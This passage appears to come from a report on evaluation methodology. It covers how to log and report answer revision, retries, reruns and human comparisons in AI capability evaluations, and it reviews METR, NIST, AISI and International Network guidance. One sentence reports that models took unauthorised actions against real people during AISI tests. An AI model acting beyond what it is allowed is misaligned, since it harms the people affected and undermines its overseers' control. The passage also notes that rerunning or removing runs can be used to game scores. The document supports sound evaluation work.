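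Repeated runs help, but five runs of 500 questions aren't the same as 2,500 independent questions. The evaluator should average the gain on each question over its five runs, then calculate the interval from the 500 averages.

Someone should also read the 62 answers that switched, because a mistake in the answer key can make a good revision look harmful. Princeton University's comment describes a similar problem on τ-bench, where grading errors penalised agents that had confidently solved a task and made them look overconfident.

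### What to log and report

A report on the worked example might contain the following entries, with invented details filling in the rest of the experiment.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | One optional revision, which the first prompt did not mention |
| First and final results | 350 and 368 of 500 |
| Four outcomes | 328 right to right, 40 wrong to right, 22 right to wrong, 110 wrong to wrong |
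| Number of revisions | 95 answers changed, including 33 from one wrong answer to another |
| Feedback | None |
| Budget | Limit of 10,000 tokens per question; the model used 6,000 on average |
| Equal-computation control | Most common of three fresh answers, 371 of 500 |
| Resets and reruns | Four questions rerun after a lost connection |
| Lasting effects | None, because the model had no tools |

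Revision improved on the first answer, but the control, voting among fresh answers, did slightly better with the same amount of computation, so these results give no reason to credit the gain to revision itself.

Published reports often omit even basic information. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including benchmark papers, developers' model reports and leaderboards. They found that 46% did not state how many submissions the model could make, 56% how many independent runs there were per task, and 69% the token budget.

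Keeping every submission is also important. In AISI's earlier data on isolated hacking challenges, only the last submission in each run was available for scoring. That is enough to calculate a success rate, but not to count how many right answers the model submitted and later replaced.

Reruns belong in the report because they are a form of retry that is easy to overlook. McFadyen and colleagues reran any run in which a single call to the model reached a 90-minute limit. That seems reasonable for a technical fault, but an evaluator who also reran disappointing results would give the model extra attempts. In a dangerous-capability test, an evaluator may instead be tempted to redo or remove successful runs to lower the score. METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation, the process of getting a model to perform at its best, treat a significantly lower score after removing or redoing runs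 as evidence of gaming.

For agents, the log should record every effect the agent caused, including those it later reversed, and whether a reset removed each one. In August 2026, AISI said it had changed its evaluation protocols after models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

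### Giving people the same rule

Comparing a model with human experts can mislead if the model gets more attempts, even when both answer the same questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for how developers report chemical and biological evaluations, with invented sample text for each requirement. One sample describes taking the best of five responses to each question, then generating up to three more where the scores were low. If each response has an independent 30% chance of being right, the best of five is right 83% of the time and the best of eight 94% of the time. An expert who has the same 30% chance on each question and takes the test once would score 30% on average.

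People can't make independent retries because they remember the last attempt. The nearest human equivalent to five fresh runs of a model is five people, so an evaluator can compare the best of five runs with the best of five experts, or the average run with the average expert. If an earlier study tested people under a fixed revision rule, rerunning the model under that rule is usually easier than recruiting new experts.

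McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state how long people had and what resources they could use. For full marks, a report must also state how long people actually spent on a typical question, how the evaluators motivated them, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. The criteria don't mention whether people could return to earlier answers, but a difference in the revision rule would clearly count as important. People's first and final answers are also worth saving, so the evaluator can compare how much people and the AI each gained from review.

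Equal time may not be a fair way to compare an agent with a person when the agent works much faster. METR describes equal spending as a natural choice, with both sides' costs converted to money if necessary. It expects agents to do better than people on most current tasks when spending is low, and people to do better when spending is high. The winner may therefore depend on the budget, so comparing them at two or three budgets is much more informative than comparing them at one.

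### What published guidance specifies

Published guidance covers retries better than revision. METR's 2024 guidelines come closest to a rule on whether a model should check its work. They distinguish "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix, from real limits on what a model can do and from trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task may cause problems on another. If an agent submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left, METR classes the failure as spurious. The evaluator can then fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the failure and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. METR classes giving up on approaches too easily, or pursuing bad ones for too long, as a trade-off.

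The choice between these remedies can greatly affect the score. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail after the agent submits without checking, and a reminder to check would rescue six of them. Rerunning with the reminder adds 6 points, while counting all 20 as successes adds 20. Counting all 20 may be a sensible safety margin in a test for dangerous capabilities, but it is a poor way to estimate reliability. The experiments on self-correction and recovery give little reason to assume that a model would have found its mistake by checking. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

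McCaslin and colleagues require developers to describe their sampling strategy, such as taking the best of several responses, and, for full marks, to state the number of runs and the token or time limits. Developers must also report results from major alternative test conditions or state that they didn't test any. A change of sampling strategy alone usually doesn't count as a major alternative condition, so readers can easily miss the effect of retries. In one of the sample tables, the score rises from 52.6% to 63.7% when the evaluators both extend the resource limit and switch from the average of five runs to the best of five, and a reader can't tell which change raised the score. The standard has no separate criterion for revision.

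Official US guidance is still in draft. The National Institute of Standards and Technology released proposed practices for automated benchmarks in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's comment says the draft presents the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft also recognises that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they recommend deliberately introducing faults and reporting how severe the failures are.

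The International Network, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published its guidance in July 2026. It recommends running several trials per question, choosing a way to combine them that fits the purpose of the test, documenting that choice, and keeping full logs. The guidance doesn't specify whether a model may revise an answer, and it leaves agentic evaluations, where undo and reset matter most, to other documents. An evaluator could therefore follow all of it and still publish a score without stating a revision rule.

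The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* aims to avoid underestimating what models can do, which suits claims about misuse better than claims about deployment. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how many times a model could submit, what feedback it received and how the evaluator divided computation between long runs and separate attempts. They want evaluators to justify those choices by the deployment or misuse they have in mind, and to compare generations of models at matched budgets. They don't recommend separately reporting the answers that revision corrected and those it made wrong.

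### A minimum version

The full design is expensive. Running six conditions five times each would increase the number of answers from 500 to as many as 15,000. For agents, McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per run for a simulated network attack, so ten runs in each of six conditions could cost about $4,800 for one task.

Testing more conditions also raises the chance of finding an effect that isn't there. With five independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%. The evaluator can guard against this by naming the main comparison before running the test. This is called preregistration, and the International Network considers it best practice.

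Three conditions are enough for most evaluations: the saved first answer, the single revision rule that fits the claim, and the equal-computation control. For a misuse claim, that rule might include test results and resets. For a deployed agent, it would be whatever the real software permits. This design can't separate the effects of feedback and resets, but someone deciding whether to release or buy the system may not need that distinction.

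The evaluator can save more compute by reusing answers and sampling. In the worked example, the first answer can serve as one of the control's three attempts, so the control needs only two more. The evaluator can revise all 150 wrong answers but only a random 100 of the 350 right ones. If six of those 100 become wrong, the estimate for all 350 is 21. The control can be run on the same 250 questions and its results weighted the same way. The whole test then takes about three times as much compute as the first answers, compared with five times for all 500 questions. Sampling increases the uncertainty because each right answer in the sample represents 3.5 in the full set.

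The model mustn't learn how the evaluator chose the answers, since more than half of those it revises are now wrong.

The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. An evaluator who can't afford even the minimum version can still state the revision rule and save the first answers. This costs almost nothing and lets someone else run the other conditions later.
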